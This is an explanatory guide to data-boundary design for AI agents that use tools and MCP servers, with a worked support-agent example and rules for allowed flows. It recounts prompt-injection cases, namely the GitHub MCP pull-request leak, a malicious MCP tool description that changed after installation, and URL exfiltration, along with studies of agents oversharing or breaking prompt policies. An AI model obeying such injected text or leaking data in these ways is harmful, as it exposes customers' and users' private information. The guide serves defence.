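# Sensitive data boundaries for AI agents that use tools, MCP servers and internal systems

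## How data moves between an agent, its tools and internal systems

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out steps by calling tools, which are functions that search a mailbox, query a database, open a file or send a message. Companies connect agents to support tickets, customer records, source code and internal documents so that the agents can do office and engineering work. These connections create a security problem because a tool call can send what the agent has just read to someone who is not allowed to see it. A data boundary is the set of rules for which data may go from one place to another, and the software that enforces those rules.

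Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024. The US National Security Agency regards MCP as the de facto standard for such connections, but its *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) warns that adoption has outpaced the protocol's security model.

### The agent loop

Suppose a software company has a support agent with three tools, one that reads tickets, one that looks up customers in a database and one that sends email. An employee asks the agent to find out why ticket 4812 is stuck and to email the hosting supplier about it.

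The application that runs the agent first assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives at one step: standing instructions, descriptions of the tools, the conversation so far and the employee's request. The application sends this to the model, usually over the network to the company that operates the model. The model returns either an answer for the employee or a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and supplies its arguments. Ordinary software, not the model, executes the call, adds the result to the context and sends the longer context back to the model. In the example, the model calls one tool to get the ticket, then another to get the record of the customer who filed it, then another to email the supplier. Finally, it produces a message telling the employee that the email has been sent.

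*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) documents this cycle for Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent that runs on a developer's own machine. Each new prompt contains the whole of the previous one, so Codex resends a file it read early in a task to the model provider at every later step. A single request can involve hundreds of tool calls, each of which adds to the context. When the text grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items that preserves the model's understanding of what went before. This replacement can't be relied on to delete sensitive data, because a customer's name may well remain in the list after the record that held it has gone.

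### Hosts, clients and servers

In MCP, the host is the application that runs the agent, such as Claude Code or Visual Studio Code, and an MCP server is a program that offers tools. The host connects to servers through MCP clients, which are connectors inside the host that each connect to exactly one server. Model Context Protocol (2026), the project's official overview, gives an example in which Visual Studio Code creates one client for a server for the error-monitoring service Sentry and another for a local filesystem server. The host requests a list of tools from every server and merges the lists into one registry for the model.

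Under the design principles in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or look into other servers, and the host enforces the boundaries between them. This isolation covers only the connections. The host puts results from all the servers into the same context, and the model can copy a line from one server's result into a call to another. *How Deep Research Agents Can Leak Your Data*, from the security blog Embrace The Red, describes the same problem in ChatGPT's research agent, where the connected services all share one trust boundary. The agent can therefore take data from one source and send it to another.

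Servers come in two forms. One uses the transport defined in Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026). The client starts the server as a subprocess, and the two exchange JSON messages, one per line, over the server's standard input and output. The server normally runs on the user's machine and can access any files the operating system allows. The host's sandbox, which limits the files and networks a program can use, may not restrict the server. Codex, for example, applies its sandbox only to its own shell tool and, as Bolin notes, leaves MCP servers to enforce their own guardrails.

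A remote server is an independent process that serves many clients, and each client message reaches it as a separate HTTP POST request. Under Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026), the client copies the tool's name into an HTTP header. This lets load balancers and gateways (services between agents and tools that can inspect and block calls) route a request without parsing its body. A server's developer may mark other parameters to be copied too. The specification advises against marking passwords, keys, tokens or personal information, because every intermediary on the route can read the headers.

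"Local" describes only where the server process runs. A local server for a cloud mail service still sends its queries across the internet to that service, and if the host uses a remote model, the results also go to the model's operator.

### One tool call

When the model in the example proposes the email to the supplier, the client sends the server a message like this:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
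  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "send_email",
    "arguments": {
      "to": "help@hosting-supplier.example",
      "subject": "Exports failing since Monday",
      "body": "Our exports stop at 2 GB. Has a quota changed?"
    }
  }
}
```

The `jsonrpc` field gives the version of the message format, and `id` lets the client match the reply to the request. `method` gives the operation, which here is running a tool. Inside `params`, `name` identifies the tool and `arguments` holds the values the model wrote. The example follows the weather lookup in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026). Both omit the required `_meta` field, which carries the protocol version and the client's capabilities. The server replies with the same `id` and a `content` list, and the host adds that content to the context.

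The `arguments` field matters most for a data boundary. The server publishes a schema that fixes the type of each argument, and software can check a call against it. But `body` is a string, which can hold any text. If the model had pasted in the customer's name, home address and contract value, the call would have passed the same check. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) defines a call as syntactically valid if it fits the tool's schema. The call is semantically authorized only if the operation and the information in it are permissible for this task, purpose and destination, which a schema check can't establish.

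### The four crossings

Data can escape at four places along this route.

Data crosses one boundary when a tool result goes to the model provider. Whatever the server returns enters the context, which is sent to whoever runs the model. Developers easily overlook this because their own code doesn't explicitly send anything. A tool function returns a value, or fails with an error message that happens to include a password, and the protocol software passes it on. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens Locally, Leaks Globally*, ran an automated code analysis over 10,655 MCP servers and flagged 1,317 of them (12.4%) as at risk of leaking credentials or personal data through tool results, error messages, logs or outbound requests. The analysis finds routes that data could take through the code, so these figures don't measure how many servers have actually leaked data.

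Data crosses again when the model writes tool arguments, which can include anything in its context. As described above, a server never sees that context directly, but it writes its own tool definitions and can include a parameter for more data than the task needs. OpenAI therefore warns in its developer guide to remote MCP servers that a malicious server can extract sensitive data from anything that enters the model's context.

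An MCP server may also pass data to another service, which a company that reviewed the server may not have reviewed. OpenAI recommends using servers hosted by the service's own provider and taking particular care with "aggregators", which pass requests to a service that someone else runs. Contractual promises can also stop applying when data is passed on. For a customer with data residency in Europe, OpenAI keeps inference and storage there only until data goes to an MCP server, after which the server's own retention and residency policies apply.

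Finally, any step can copy data into logs, which have their own readers, or into memory. A stdio server may print diagnostic messages that the client captures or forwards. Yan and colleagues found servers that logged access tokens, which let their holder use a service, in plain text. Anyone with access to the machine could read and reuse them. OpenAI's interface keeps a record of data sent to MCP servers for 30 days if the developer has turned storage on, unless the organisation has a zero-retention arrangement. An agent with long-term memory can save a detail from one task and use it in another, perhaps for a different user. Investigators still need logs after an incident, and the NSA criticises many MCP implementations for recording too little.

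### Permission to read and permission to send

Most organisations already have access control rules that set who may open a record or use an application. An agent can follow these rules and still send sensitive data to the wrong recipient. The support agent, for example, may read the customer database and send email because its job requires both. If it emails a customer's record to the hosting supplier, which should never have it, both checks work as designed: the database permits the read and the mail system permits the message.

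Ordinary tool permissions lack flow control, which governs where data may go after someone has legitimately read it. According to Dong and colleagues, these permissions determine whether an agent may invoke a tool, but not which values may go into which argument, for what purpose or to what destination. Their standard comes from contextual integrity, a theory of privacy in which the appropriateness of an information flow depends on its sender, its recipient, the person it concerns, the type of information and the conditions of sharing. For example, a postal address is appropriate in a delivery order but not in a product-support request. The address is equally sensitive in both, so a rule based only on sensitivity cannot distinguish the two cases.

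Read-only tools can still leak data. OpenAI gives the example of a web page that instructs the model to look up a customer in the company's database and put the customer's email address into a URL. When the agent fetches that URL, the site's owner receives the email address. Both tools are read-only in the everyday sense, but any tool whose arguments leave the organisation can also send data out.

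The gap predates AI agents. Employees who can open the payroll file can usually also send email, and employers rely on their judgement not to email the file. With an agent, employers rely on a model's judgement instead.

### Three causes of leaks

A model's mistake can expose sensitive data even when there is no attacker. *Information-flow control*, a Microsoft engineering post from June 2026, gives the example of a user, Alex, who asks an agent to deal with the unanswered email in his inbox. One message, from Priya, previews the quarterly sales. Another is from Marco, who is curious about the numbers but isn't allowed to see them yet. Alex is allowed to read both messages, and nobody has tampered with anything, but an agent working on its own may still include Priya's figures in its reply to Marco.

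Measurements suggest that such oversharing is common. *ToolMinimize* (2026) reports that, across three models and 20 realistic tasks, 81% to 88% of tool calls made with ordinary prompts contained sensitive data the task did not require. In the best case, GPT-4o with an added privacy instruction, more than a third of calls still did. GPT-4o is an old model, and these percentages cannot be assumed to hold for current ones, but the problem remains. In an example from *AgentCIScope* (2026), an HR employee asks an agent running on the much newer GPT-6 Astra to send an update about a candidate using Gmail and Google Docs, and the agent discloses sensitive information unnecessarily. In the same evaluation, agents were much better at withholding obvious identifiers, such as credit card numbers, than details that are sensitive only in context, such as personal preferences. This limits the value of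 relying on the model's discretion, since a simple pattern filter can also catch card numbers.

Prompt injection is text in material the agent reads (a web page, an email, a ticket) that makes the agent follow an outsider's instructions. It works because instructions and data reach the model in the same context, and models cannot reliably distinguish which text has authority. In one demonstration that Microsoft recounts, a malicious user opened an issue in a public GitHub repository, asking for information from a private one. An agent acting for an employee with access to both could then post the private material as a public comment. In the NSA's account, authorization failed because the agent's user had granted the GitHub tools blanket access to public and private repositories, with nothing to limit them to the task.

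An injection can cause a leak without diverting the agent from its task. Dong and colleagues asked models to prepare a product offer and gave them a memo claiming that the customer's age, gender, income and occupation were required. In 90 of the 120 sessions, the prompt also contained an explicit policy restricting the use of those details, and the model violated it in 40 of the 90. Under the strictest wording, the two DeepSeek configurations disclosed nothing, while the three Claude configurations disclosed details in 8 of 18 sessions. The sample was small, the profiles were synthetic, and the researchers intercepted the calls before anything left the machine, so these are rates of proposed leaks. Even so, they show that putting a policy in the prompt does not ensure that the model will follow it.

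The remaining cause is the server itself. Some servers leak data through carelessness, such as those that log their tokens, while malicious ones do so deliberately and can also expose data from other servers. The NSA describes a demonstration in which researchers connected a malicious server to a host that also used a trusted WhatsApp server. The malicious tool's description, which the model reads as part of its context, led the agent to expose the user's WhatsApp messages. The description was harmless at installation and changed only after the tool's second use. Nothing required the user to approve the tool again after the change, or prevented text from one server from influencing how the agent used another server's data.

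These causes call for different remedies. A filter that recognises injected instructions will not stop the reply to Marco, and a model with good judgement cannot stop a server from writing passwords to a log. For the first two causes, Microsoft offers a rule of thumb that anything an agent can do in response to a user's prompt can also happen through a model's mistake or an attacker's prompt injection. The designer then doesn't have to predict which will occur. The support agent can read any customer record and write to any email address, so its designer should assume that it will some day send a record to the wrong address, whatever its instructions, and ask what outside the model would stop the message. The rule does not cover what a server does with the data it receives. Limits on the agent no longer protect data once it has reached the server, so the important decision is whether to send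 it there at all.

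## Listing the data, the tools and the paths between them

A designer who assumes the agent will someday send a record to the wrong address needs to know which records it can reach and which addresses it can write to. The designer therefore lists the sources, tools and destinations, then checks every path from a source to a destination.

Suppose the software company has given its support agent two more tools, so that it now has five:

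- `read_ticket` returns a support ticket, including the text the customer wrote.
- `read_customer` returns a customer's record, which has 40 fields.
- `search_wiki` searches the company's internal wiki.
- `web_search` sends a query to an outside search company and returns the results.
- `send_email` sends a message to any address.

The company's security team reviewed each tool separately and approved all five.

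### Sources, tools and destinations

The first part of the inventory has a row for each place the agent gets data.

| Source | Owner | Sensitivity | Who can write to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tickets | Head of support | Confidential; customers sometimes paste in passwords | Any customer |
| Customer records | Head of sales | Confidential; personal and commercial data | Staff, plus customers for a few fields |
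| Wiki | Head of engineering | Internal | Any employee |
| Web results | Nobody in the company | Public | Anyone |

The owner is the person who can decide who else may see the data. Sensitivity depends on who may read a source, and trustworthiness depends on who can write to it. A source can be both sensitive and untrustworthy, as tickets are. "Who can write to it" is a better column than "trusted: yes or no" because someone can check the answer, and filling it in also reveals exceptions. For example, if customers can edit their own company name, an outsider can put an instruction into that field of an otherwise reliable record. An employee who pastes a customer's message into the wiki also adds outside text to it.

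| Tool | Can read | Can write | Contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read_ticket` | Every customer's tickets | Nothing | Ticket system |
| `read_customer` | All 40 fields of any record | Nothing | Customer database |
| `search_wiki` | Every page open to support staff | Nothing | Wiki |
| `web_search` | Public web pages | Search queries | Outside search company |
| `send_email` | Nothing | Messages | Any email address |

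These entries should come from the tool's code and credentials, because its description may leave out how much data the tool can reach. For example, "Returns a ticket" is an accurate description of `read_ticket`, but the tool's credential opens every ticket from every customer.

Destinations take the most work to identify, because an address often reaches more people than its name suggests. A message to the hosting supplier's help address may go into a ticket system that all its support staff and contractors can read. A `web_search` query goes to the search company, and if the tool also opens the pages it finds, each site's owner can see the web address it requested. The list also needs destinations that aren't named in any tool, such as the model provider and the logs. The employee's chat window can be another. If it loads images from outside addresses, the agent can send data out without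 calling a tool by putting the data in an image's address.

### The paths through the support agent

A table with the data sources as rows and the tools' destinations as columns shows the paths between them. This version omits the columns for the model provider and the logs to keep the table readable.

| From | To the search company | To an outside email address | To a colleague's address |
|---|---|---|---|
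| Tickets | Leak if the query includes a name or password | Leak unless the recipient wrote the ticket | Usually fine |
| Customer records | Leak | Leak, apart from details the recipient needs | Leak if the colleague may not open the record |
| Wiki | Leak if the query reveals internal plans | Leak unless the page is public anyway | Usually fine |
| Web results | Nothing to leak | Nothing to leak | Nothing to leak |

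Six of the 12 paths take company data outside the company. The path from customer records to an outside email address is the worst, because all 40 fields fit in a single message. The company can't close all six, because the hosting supplier needs the error message from the ticket. Each path therefore needs a rule for what may pass along it.

One new tool can add several paths to the table. If the company adds a sixth tool that posts to its public status page, tickets, customer records and wiki pages each gain another way out, even though the five existing tools haven't changed. Someone who reviewed only the new tool would see that it can publish short messages, but not which data could reach it.

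### The lethal trifecta

An outsider who wants to steal data along one of these paths also needs a way to instruct the agent. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) gives the name "lethal trifecta" to the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. He argues that an attacker can easily trick an agent with all three into fetching private data and sending it out.

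In the support agent, `read_ticket`, `read_customer` and `search_wiki` return private data. `read_ticket` and `web_search` bring in text from outsiders, and `web_search` and `send_email` send data out. Each tool passed its review because none does all three. But four of the ten possible pairs of tools complete the trifecta: `read_ticket` with `send_email`, and `web_search` with any of the three tools that return private data. Removing `send_email`, the tool that looks most dangerous, would eliminate only one of these pairs.

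This count assumes that the attacker can see what `web_search` sends, for example by owning a page that the tool opens. If the tool only sends queries to a reputable search company, the three pairs that include it still expose data to that company, but not to the attacker. The pair of `read_ticket` and `send_email` is unsafe either way, because a customer could write a ticket that tells the agent to email other customers' tickets to an outside address.

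The trifecta is a test for data theft, and an agent that passes it can still leak data by mistake. For example, an agent with only `read_customer` and `send_email` sees almost no outside text, but it could still email a customer's home address to the hosting supplier. The table of paths covers both theft and accidental leaks.

Willison lists more than a dozen cases of trifecta attacks since 2023, in products including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft 365 Copilot. He notes that vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. A company that combines tools from several suppliers has no vendor to do this for it. Willison thinks MCP makes the problem worse because it encourages people to mix tools this way.

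A related guideline, the "Agents Rule of Two", allows an agent at most two of three properties: processing untrusted input, accessing sensitive systems and changing anything outside itself. In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an article for the security company Sophos, McKerchar explains why useful agents tend to break this rule. People want an agent to read their data, understand outside material and then act, and pilot projects fail when the agent can't do enough of this. McKerchar also concedes that the best-known attacks are researchers' demonstrations and that no large company has yet suffered a widely known catastrophe. However, Google researchers who examined a large archive of public web pages found 32% more malicious injection attempts in February 2026 than in November 2025.

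### The GitHub MCP server case

GitHub's official MCP server once provided all three parts of the trifecta by itself. GitHub hosts software projects in public or private repositories, and anyone with an account can normally file an issue (a bug report or request) in a public one. The leak that the NSA attributes to blanket access was a demonstration in May 2025 by two researchers at Invariant Labs, a Zurich security company. *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes it.

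Researchers set up a demonstration account with one public repository and several private ones, and connected it to Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, through GitHub's MCP server. They then filed an issue containing instructions for the agent in the public repository. The account's user asked the agent only to look at the open issues. The agent read the planted issue, fetched material from the private repositories and put it into a pull request, a proposed change to the code, in the public repository. Anyone could then read the names of the user's private projects, their plan to move to South America and their salary.

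All the software worked as intended. The server was genuine, unlike the malicious one in the WhatsApp demonstration, and its code had no bug for GitHub to patch. The failure came from three things the company's inventory would have recorded: a source open to any outsider, a credential that also covered private repositories, and a destination anyone can read. Claude Desktop asked for approval of each tool call by default, but the researchers note that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching.

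Invariant Labs proposed limiting the agent to one repository per session. Software outside the model compares the repository named in each call with those in earlier calls, and blocks the call if the name or owner differs. In the demonstration, the agent would still have read the planted issue, but the rule would then have stopped it from opening any private repository. The rule is easy to check, but it also blocks legitimate tasks that span two repositories, such as copying a fix from one to the other. It also covers only GitHub's tools, so an agent that had `send_email` could still email out the contents of the one repository it was allowed to open. A more precise rule would let the agent read the private repository and block only the public pull request, but enforcing it would require labels that stay attached to the data as it moves between tools. Invariant wrote its rule for a product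 it sells, though a company could enforce the same limit with other software.

In August 2025, GitHub began scanning the inputs of its remote server's tool calls in public repositories and blocking any that contained passwords, keys or similar secrets (GitHub, 2025). It warned that this would not stop leaks of other data. The scan would probably have let the demonstration's pull request through, because the salary and plan to emigrate it contained don't look like passwords or keys.

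Lockdown mode, which GitHub (2025) introduced that December, restricts the untrusted content instead. When it is on, the server withholds issues, pull requests and comments in public repositories unless their author has permission to change the code. This would have hidden the planted issue, but it also hides genuine bug reports from outsiders, so a project can't use it with an agent that sorts those reports. The same release lets users load only selected tools, so an agent that only summarises issues can run without the tool that opens pull requests.

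Such controls can have bugs too. The security company Aikido lists a flaw in lockdown mode that could cause an incorrect permission check and let an outsider's text through. The flaw was present up to version 1.0.2 of the server and was fixed in 1.0.3. An inventory entry of "GitHub server, lockdown on" without the version number would not show whether the server had this flaw.

### Splitting the tools between agents or sessions

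The support company can remove paths and keep all five tools by putting `read_ticket`, `read_customer` and `search_wiki` in one session and `web_search` and `send_email` in another. The first session has private data and untrusted text but no tool that sends anything out. A web page can still trick the agent in the second session, but the context there contains no customer record to steal.

For ticket 4812, the employee asks the first session why exports are failing and learns that they stop at 2 GB. The employee then opens the second session and has it ask the hosting supplier whether a quota has changed. The only company data in the second session is what the employee typed. Using two sessions takes the employee an extra minute or so, and it rules out some useful work, such as having the agent answer customers directly with details from their records.

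If software carries the first agent's findings to the second, the handoff needs its own row in the table of paths. The first agent might write a summary that includes the customer's name and contract value, and the second might paste it into an email. This restores the path from the customer record to the outside address, with one more step. McKerchar describes injected instructions that pass from one agent to another in a message, or through a memory or database that both use, so two sessions that share long-term memory are not separate.

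The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) recommends separate agents for different functions, with strict boundaries and controls on the handoffs. It is a joint guide by six government cyber security agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. For the support agent, the handoff could be a form with a product name, an error code from a fixed list and a file size, rather than a free-text summary, which could contain all 40 fields.

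### Grouping tools by data classification

A company with hundreds of tools can't examine every pair of tools by hand. The NSA suggests assigning tools and models to zones based on data classification. Tools open to the public handle public data, such as weather reports. The company separates tools that handle health records, financial information or other regulated data, and explicitly controls access to them.

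In the support company, `web_search` belongs in a public zone, `search_wiki` in an internal one, and `read_ticket` and `read_customer` in a confidential one. `send_email` doesn't fit in a single zone because the address determines who reads the email. The company could replace it with two tools in different zones, one that writes only to colleagues and one that writes to outside addresses.

Zones based on sensitivity alone don't show who can write the data. `read_ticket` and `read_customer` share a zone because both return confidential data, but any customer can write a ticket. In separate advice on trust zones, the NSA says a privileged model should not blindly accept data from a user-facing component. Each tool therefore needs one entry for the sensitivity of its data and another for who can write that data.

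The NSA also prefers a local MCP server for private data. This keeps the data from the operator of a remote server, but the model provider and any cloud service behind the local server can still read it.

The six agencies' joint guide is stricter. It advises organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, that rules out the support agent. A company that goes ahead anyway can check its inventory against one of the guide's hypothetical scenarios. In it, an organisation adds an outside supplier's scheduling component to an agent that handles support tickets, without properly reviewing the component's privileges. An attacker takes over the component, uses permissions that the agent checked only at start-up, and moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.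 An inventory limited to the agent's own tools would omit both the component and the neighbouring agents.

### Finding servers that nobody registered

Employees can connect an agent to an MCP server without telling the security team, which leaves a source, a destination or both missing from the inventory. mcp.directory's *MCP Security 2026* summarises a list of top MCP risks from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, and the list has a separate entry for these "shadow" servers. Finding them requires both an inventory of employees' machines and DNS or proxy logs, which record the outside hosts those machines contact.

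The NSA also recommends regular network scans to find servers that lack authentication, run outdated versions or have open connections to the internet. Servers may change ports, so comparing successive scans helps reveal new ones. A network scan won't find a stdio server, which doesn't need to open a port, so the security team has to look for it in the host's configuration files and running processes. Proxy logs show a remote server only if its traffic passes through the proxy.

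After finding a server, the team can add it to the inventory or block it. The joint guide recommends a trusted registry of outside components and an allow list of approved tools and versions, which the organisation verifies regularly. A listing in a public marketplace does not replace that review. When the security company OX Security submitted a malicious test server to 11 marketplaces, nine accepted it, while GitHub's registry blocked it.

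OX also examined the public registries, and its research lead describes the results in The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026). The team found 5,095 unique hostnames in 15,465 server listings. Of these hostnames, 15.6% led to machines outside the United States, including 19 in China and 18 in Russia. About 23 (0.45%) used consumer tunnelling services, which suggests that the servers ran on personal computers. About 117 (2.3%) no longer led anywhere, and six of those were on expired domains that anyone could register for $4 to $12 a year. The buyer would receive requests from any agent still configured to use the old server.

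The research lead gives the number of registries as five, while Muncaster (2026), in *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn*, names three. More importantly, the study counts available servers, so it doesn't show how many companies use them or whether any has lost data through one. A foreign server isn't dangerous in itself, but for a European company that must keep personal data in Europe, the roughly 82% of hostnames inside the United States are the larger concern. OX sells security products, so it has an interest in alarming results, but the expired domains are easy to check for.

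A hostname's location also shows only where the first machine is. The operator can forward data to another country or move the server later, and MCP has no concept of geographic region that a client could use to refuse either change. The published source code doesn't establish where data goes either, because a remote server can run different code. The inventory therefore needs the name of the organisation that operates each remote server and the date someone last confirmed this.

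## Writing rules for what may be passed to each tool

The rules for the support agent's paths have to be precise enough for software to apply to a single tool call.

### Why "confidential" cannot decide a case

Suppose ticket 4812 is labelled confidential. The agent may quote it back to the customer who wrote it and send part of it to the hosting supplier, but must not send any of it to another customer. The label is the same in all three cases, so software that relies on the label alone would either stop the agent from answering customers or could let it send the ticket to the wrong one.

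Contextual integrity, the theory of privacy that Dong and colleagues used, supplies what the label lacks by describing each transfer with five parameters: the subject, the sender, the recipient, the type of information and the transmission principle. The transmission principle is the condition under which the information passes, such as the subject's agreement or the recipient's need for it in a particular job. Changing any one of the five can make a proper transfer improper. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out the theory in 2004, and *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (2026) credits a 2006 paper by Barth and colleagues with the formal version.

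*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) is a test based on this idea. It gives models long lists of facts about invented people and has them write messages to various recipients, so that a fact one recipient needs is improper to share with another. One message to an HR benefits coordinator about a divorce included the court's case number, and another to emergency-room staff mentioned a withheld bonus.

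The theory doesn't supply the norms, so for the support agent, the owner of each source in the inventory has to decide what the hosting supplier needs to know.

### A format for the rules

A rule can have six parts: source, fields, purpose, destination, condition and outcome. The source and fields identify the subject and the type of information, and the destination is the recipient. The purpose and condition together state the transmission principle. The sender is always the support company here, so it doesn't need a column.

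The rules have four possible outcomes. "Allow" sends the call unchanged, "transform" changes its arguments before sending it, "ask" holds it until a person decides, and "deny" blocks it. The software that applies the rules, called a policy engine, runs outside the model.

For `web_search`, the destination is always the outside search company:

| Source | Fields | Purpose | Destination | Condition | Outcome |
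|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tickets | Error code, product, version | Diagnose a fault | Search company | Values come from fixed lists | Allow |
| Tickets | Error message | Diagnose a fault | Search company | No names, addresses, account numbers or file paths remain | Transform |
| Wiki | Public help pages | Diagnose a fault | Search company | The page is already on the public site | Allow |
| Customer records | All | Any | Search company | None | Deny |
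| Anything else | Any | Any | Search company | None | Deny |

These rules check one query at a time, but several harmless queries can together reveal private information. Gurung, Gella and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MosaicLeaks* with 1,001 research tasks, most of which combined private company documents with web pages. In their example, an agent searches twice for a retailer's online traffic growth in 2020 and then searches for something else using the figure 15%. Anyone who sees all three queries can infer that the retailer's traffic grew by 15%. When a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, did the tasks, a second model that saw only its web queries recovered at least part of a private fact in 34.0% of them. Training the small model to protect privacy as well as answer correctly cut this to 6.5%. Also removing every named entity from its queries cut it to 1.1%, but reduced the share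 of tasks it fully solved from 58.1% to 52.6%. The support company could keep customers' names and exact business figures out of every query, and have the policy engine check each new query together with the earlier ones from the same task.

If the search tool also opens pages, the rules have to cover the addresses it requests. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) cites a test on live shopping sites in which agents overshared five times as often through clicks and navigation as through written text.

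The rules for `send_email` depend much more on the destination:

| Source | Fields | Purpose | Destination | Condition | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tickets | The customer's own text | Answer the customer | Person who filed the ticket | Address matches the ticket system's record | Allow |
| Tickets | Error message, time, file size | Get a fault fixed | Hosting supplier's help address | No customer or file names remain | Transform |
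| Customer records | Hosting account number | Get a fault fixed | Hosting supplier's help address | Record belongs to the ticket's customer | Allow |
| Customer records | Contract and contact details | Answer the customer | That customer | Address matches the customer record | Ask |
| Customer records | Any | Handle a ticket | Colleague | Colleague may open the record | Allow |
| Anything else | Any | Any | Any | None | Deny |

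If one email combines data from several rows, the strictest outcome should apply to the whole message.

### An error message with a customer's name in it

Suppose the error message in ticket 4812 is `Export failed: /exports/oneill-dental/patients.csv exceeds 2 GB`. The supplier needs the size limit, but the file path also reveals the customer's name and that the file holds patient records, which the supplier doesn't need. Blocking the email would leave the fault unfixed, so the policy engine changes the message to `Export failed: [file] exceeds 2 GB` and lets the agent add the hosting account number, which the supplier issued and can use to find the right storage.

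Now suppose the export fails because the supplier's software can't handle the apostrophe in "O'Neill". Removing the name would hide the cause of the fault. The policy engine can't detect this, but the agent might, so the company can let the agent ask an employee to approve the original text. The employee may find a better solution, such as reproducing the fault with an invented name that also has an apostrophe.

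This only works if the policy engine returns its reason for refusing the call to the agent. *AskWearables* (2026), a study of agents that use data from wearable devices, recommends that a denial point to what the rules allow. It also recommends logging both releases and denials with their reasons, and fixing the purpose when the user consents instead of accepting it from the request. If the purpose came from the request, an agent that has read a malicious ticket could write "get a fault fixed" as the purpose of any email. In the support company, the application can set the purpose when the employee opens the task.

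The transform also depends on finding every name. The policy engine can look up the customer's name in the record and search the message for it, but it would still miss a description such as "the dental practice by the harbour". General-purpose detectors do worse. The standard detector in *ToolMinimize*, which rewrites tool arguments, found only about 43% of direct identifiers such as email addresses and phone numbers, and 74% with an extra language-processing component.

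### The default, and rules for single arguments

Every set of rules needs a default for calls that match none of them. Missing rules are easier to notice under default-deny, because they block legitimate calls until someone complains and the company adds the rule. Under default-allow, a missing rule lets data out, possibly without anyone noticing.

A default-allow list would also tend to protect the wrong data. In *AgentCIScope*, agents on average leaked 17.1% of the credit card details they should have withheld and 29.4% of US social security numbers, but 76.5% of booking details and 84.7% of personal preferences. Someone listing forbidden data will probably start with card and social security numbers, which agents leak least, and may not think to include hotel bookings.

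Default-deny also causes problems, because employees who are repeatedly refused will copy the data across by hand or press for a blanket exemption. A reasonable compromise for the support company is to deny unlisted transfers to outsiders but allow transfers to colleagues who can already open the source.

The company also has to choose between rules for whole tools and rules for individual arguments. A rule for `send_email` as a whole is easy to write and audit, but it can't distinguish a fault report from a copy of the customer database. Rules for arguments can treat `to` and `body` separately, and software can check `to` for an exact match against a list of addresses.

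A rule that only allows or blocks a whole tool can't remove sensitive details from a call. *ToolMinimize* gives the example of a user who asks about the weather near their oncologist at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer centre in New York. The agent passes the centre's full name and address to a weather service that needs only the city. Blocking the call loses the forecast, and allowing it reveals the user's probable illness. Rewriting the `location` argument to "New York, NY" gets the forecast without revealing the illness. Across 307 live calls by three older models, such rewriting lowered the paper's own score for exposed data by 81% to 92%, and every rewritten argument remained valid for its tool. If the rewriting fails, the software blocks the call by default. The paper doesn't cover prompt injection, so these figures don't show how well rewriting would work against an attacker.

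Most of the risk is in free text. *AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 246 tasks on copies of Reddit, GitLab and a shopping site, giving them private details that the tasks didn't need. At least one model leaked some of these details in 89 of the 96 tasks that involved writing a Reddit post, but in only one of the 26 that involved adding a product to a wish list. The support company could therefore replace emails to the supplier with a `report_fault` tool that accepts only an account number, an error code, a file size and a time. That leaves little room for a customer's name, but it also means the agent can't use the tool to describe an unusual fault.

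### What data protection law requires

When the data is personal, the law limits what these rules may allow. Article 5 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, requires that personal data be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purposes of the processing, a principle called data minimisation. The same article requires the organisation to specify those purposes and not to use the data in ways incompatible with them. The UK's version of the law contains the same principles. The support agent would breach data minimisation by emailing a customer's home address to the hosting supplier, even if the email were encrypted and the supplier trustworthy, because the supplier doesn't need the address to fix an export.

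The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published a report on agents in January 2026. According to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, the ICO presents the report as early thinking, not guidance, so it indicates how the regulator may apply the law but adds no duties. The report advises organisations to specify a purpose for each stage of processing. As quoted by NAVEX, a compliance company, it also says an organisation must have a "justifiable reason" for the agent to access and use the information. According to the law firm Knights, one risk in the report is that organisations set purposes too broadly in order to cover open-ended tasks. "Customer support" would probably be too broad for the purpose column, since it could justify almost any transfer in the table. The company can test each field against a narrower purpose, such as "Get a fault fixed".

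This test is harder to apply to an agent than to ordinary software. A form has fixed fields, so someone can decide in advance which to require. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that a request in everyday language doesn't define what data it needs, and that developers find it hard to give an agent minimal privileges before they know what that data is. The support company can narrow the problem by writing rules for the tasks it expects and sending the rest to a person.

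US health privacy law has a similar standard, called "minimum necessary". Under the HIPAA Privacy Rule, healthcare providers, insurers and the companies that handle patient data for them must make reasonable efforts to limit what they use, disclose or request to the minimum the purpose requires. Exceptions include disclosures to a provider for treatment and to the patient. For routine disclosures, the provider or insurer must have standing policies that limit the data. For others, it must review each request against criteria set in advance. This fits the rule format well, with "allow" and "transform" for routine transfers and "ask" for unusual ones. If O'Neill Dental is an American practice and its export holds patient records, the support company has to meet the minimum necessary standard when it emails the supplier.

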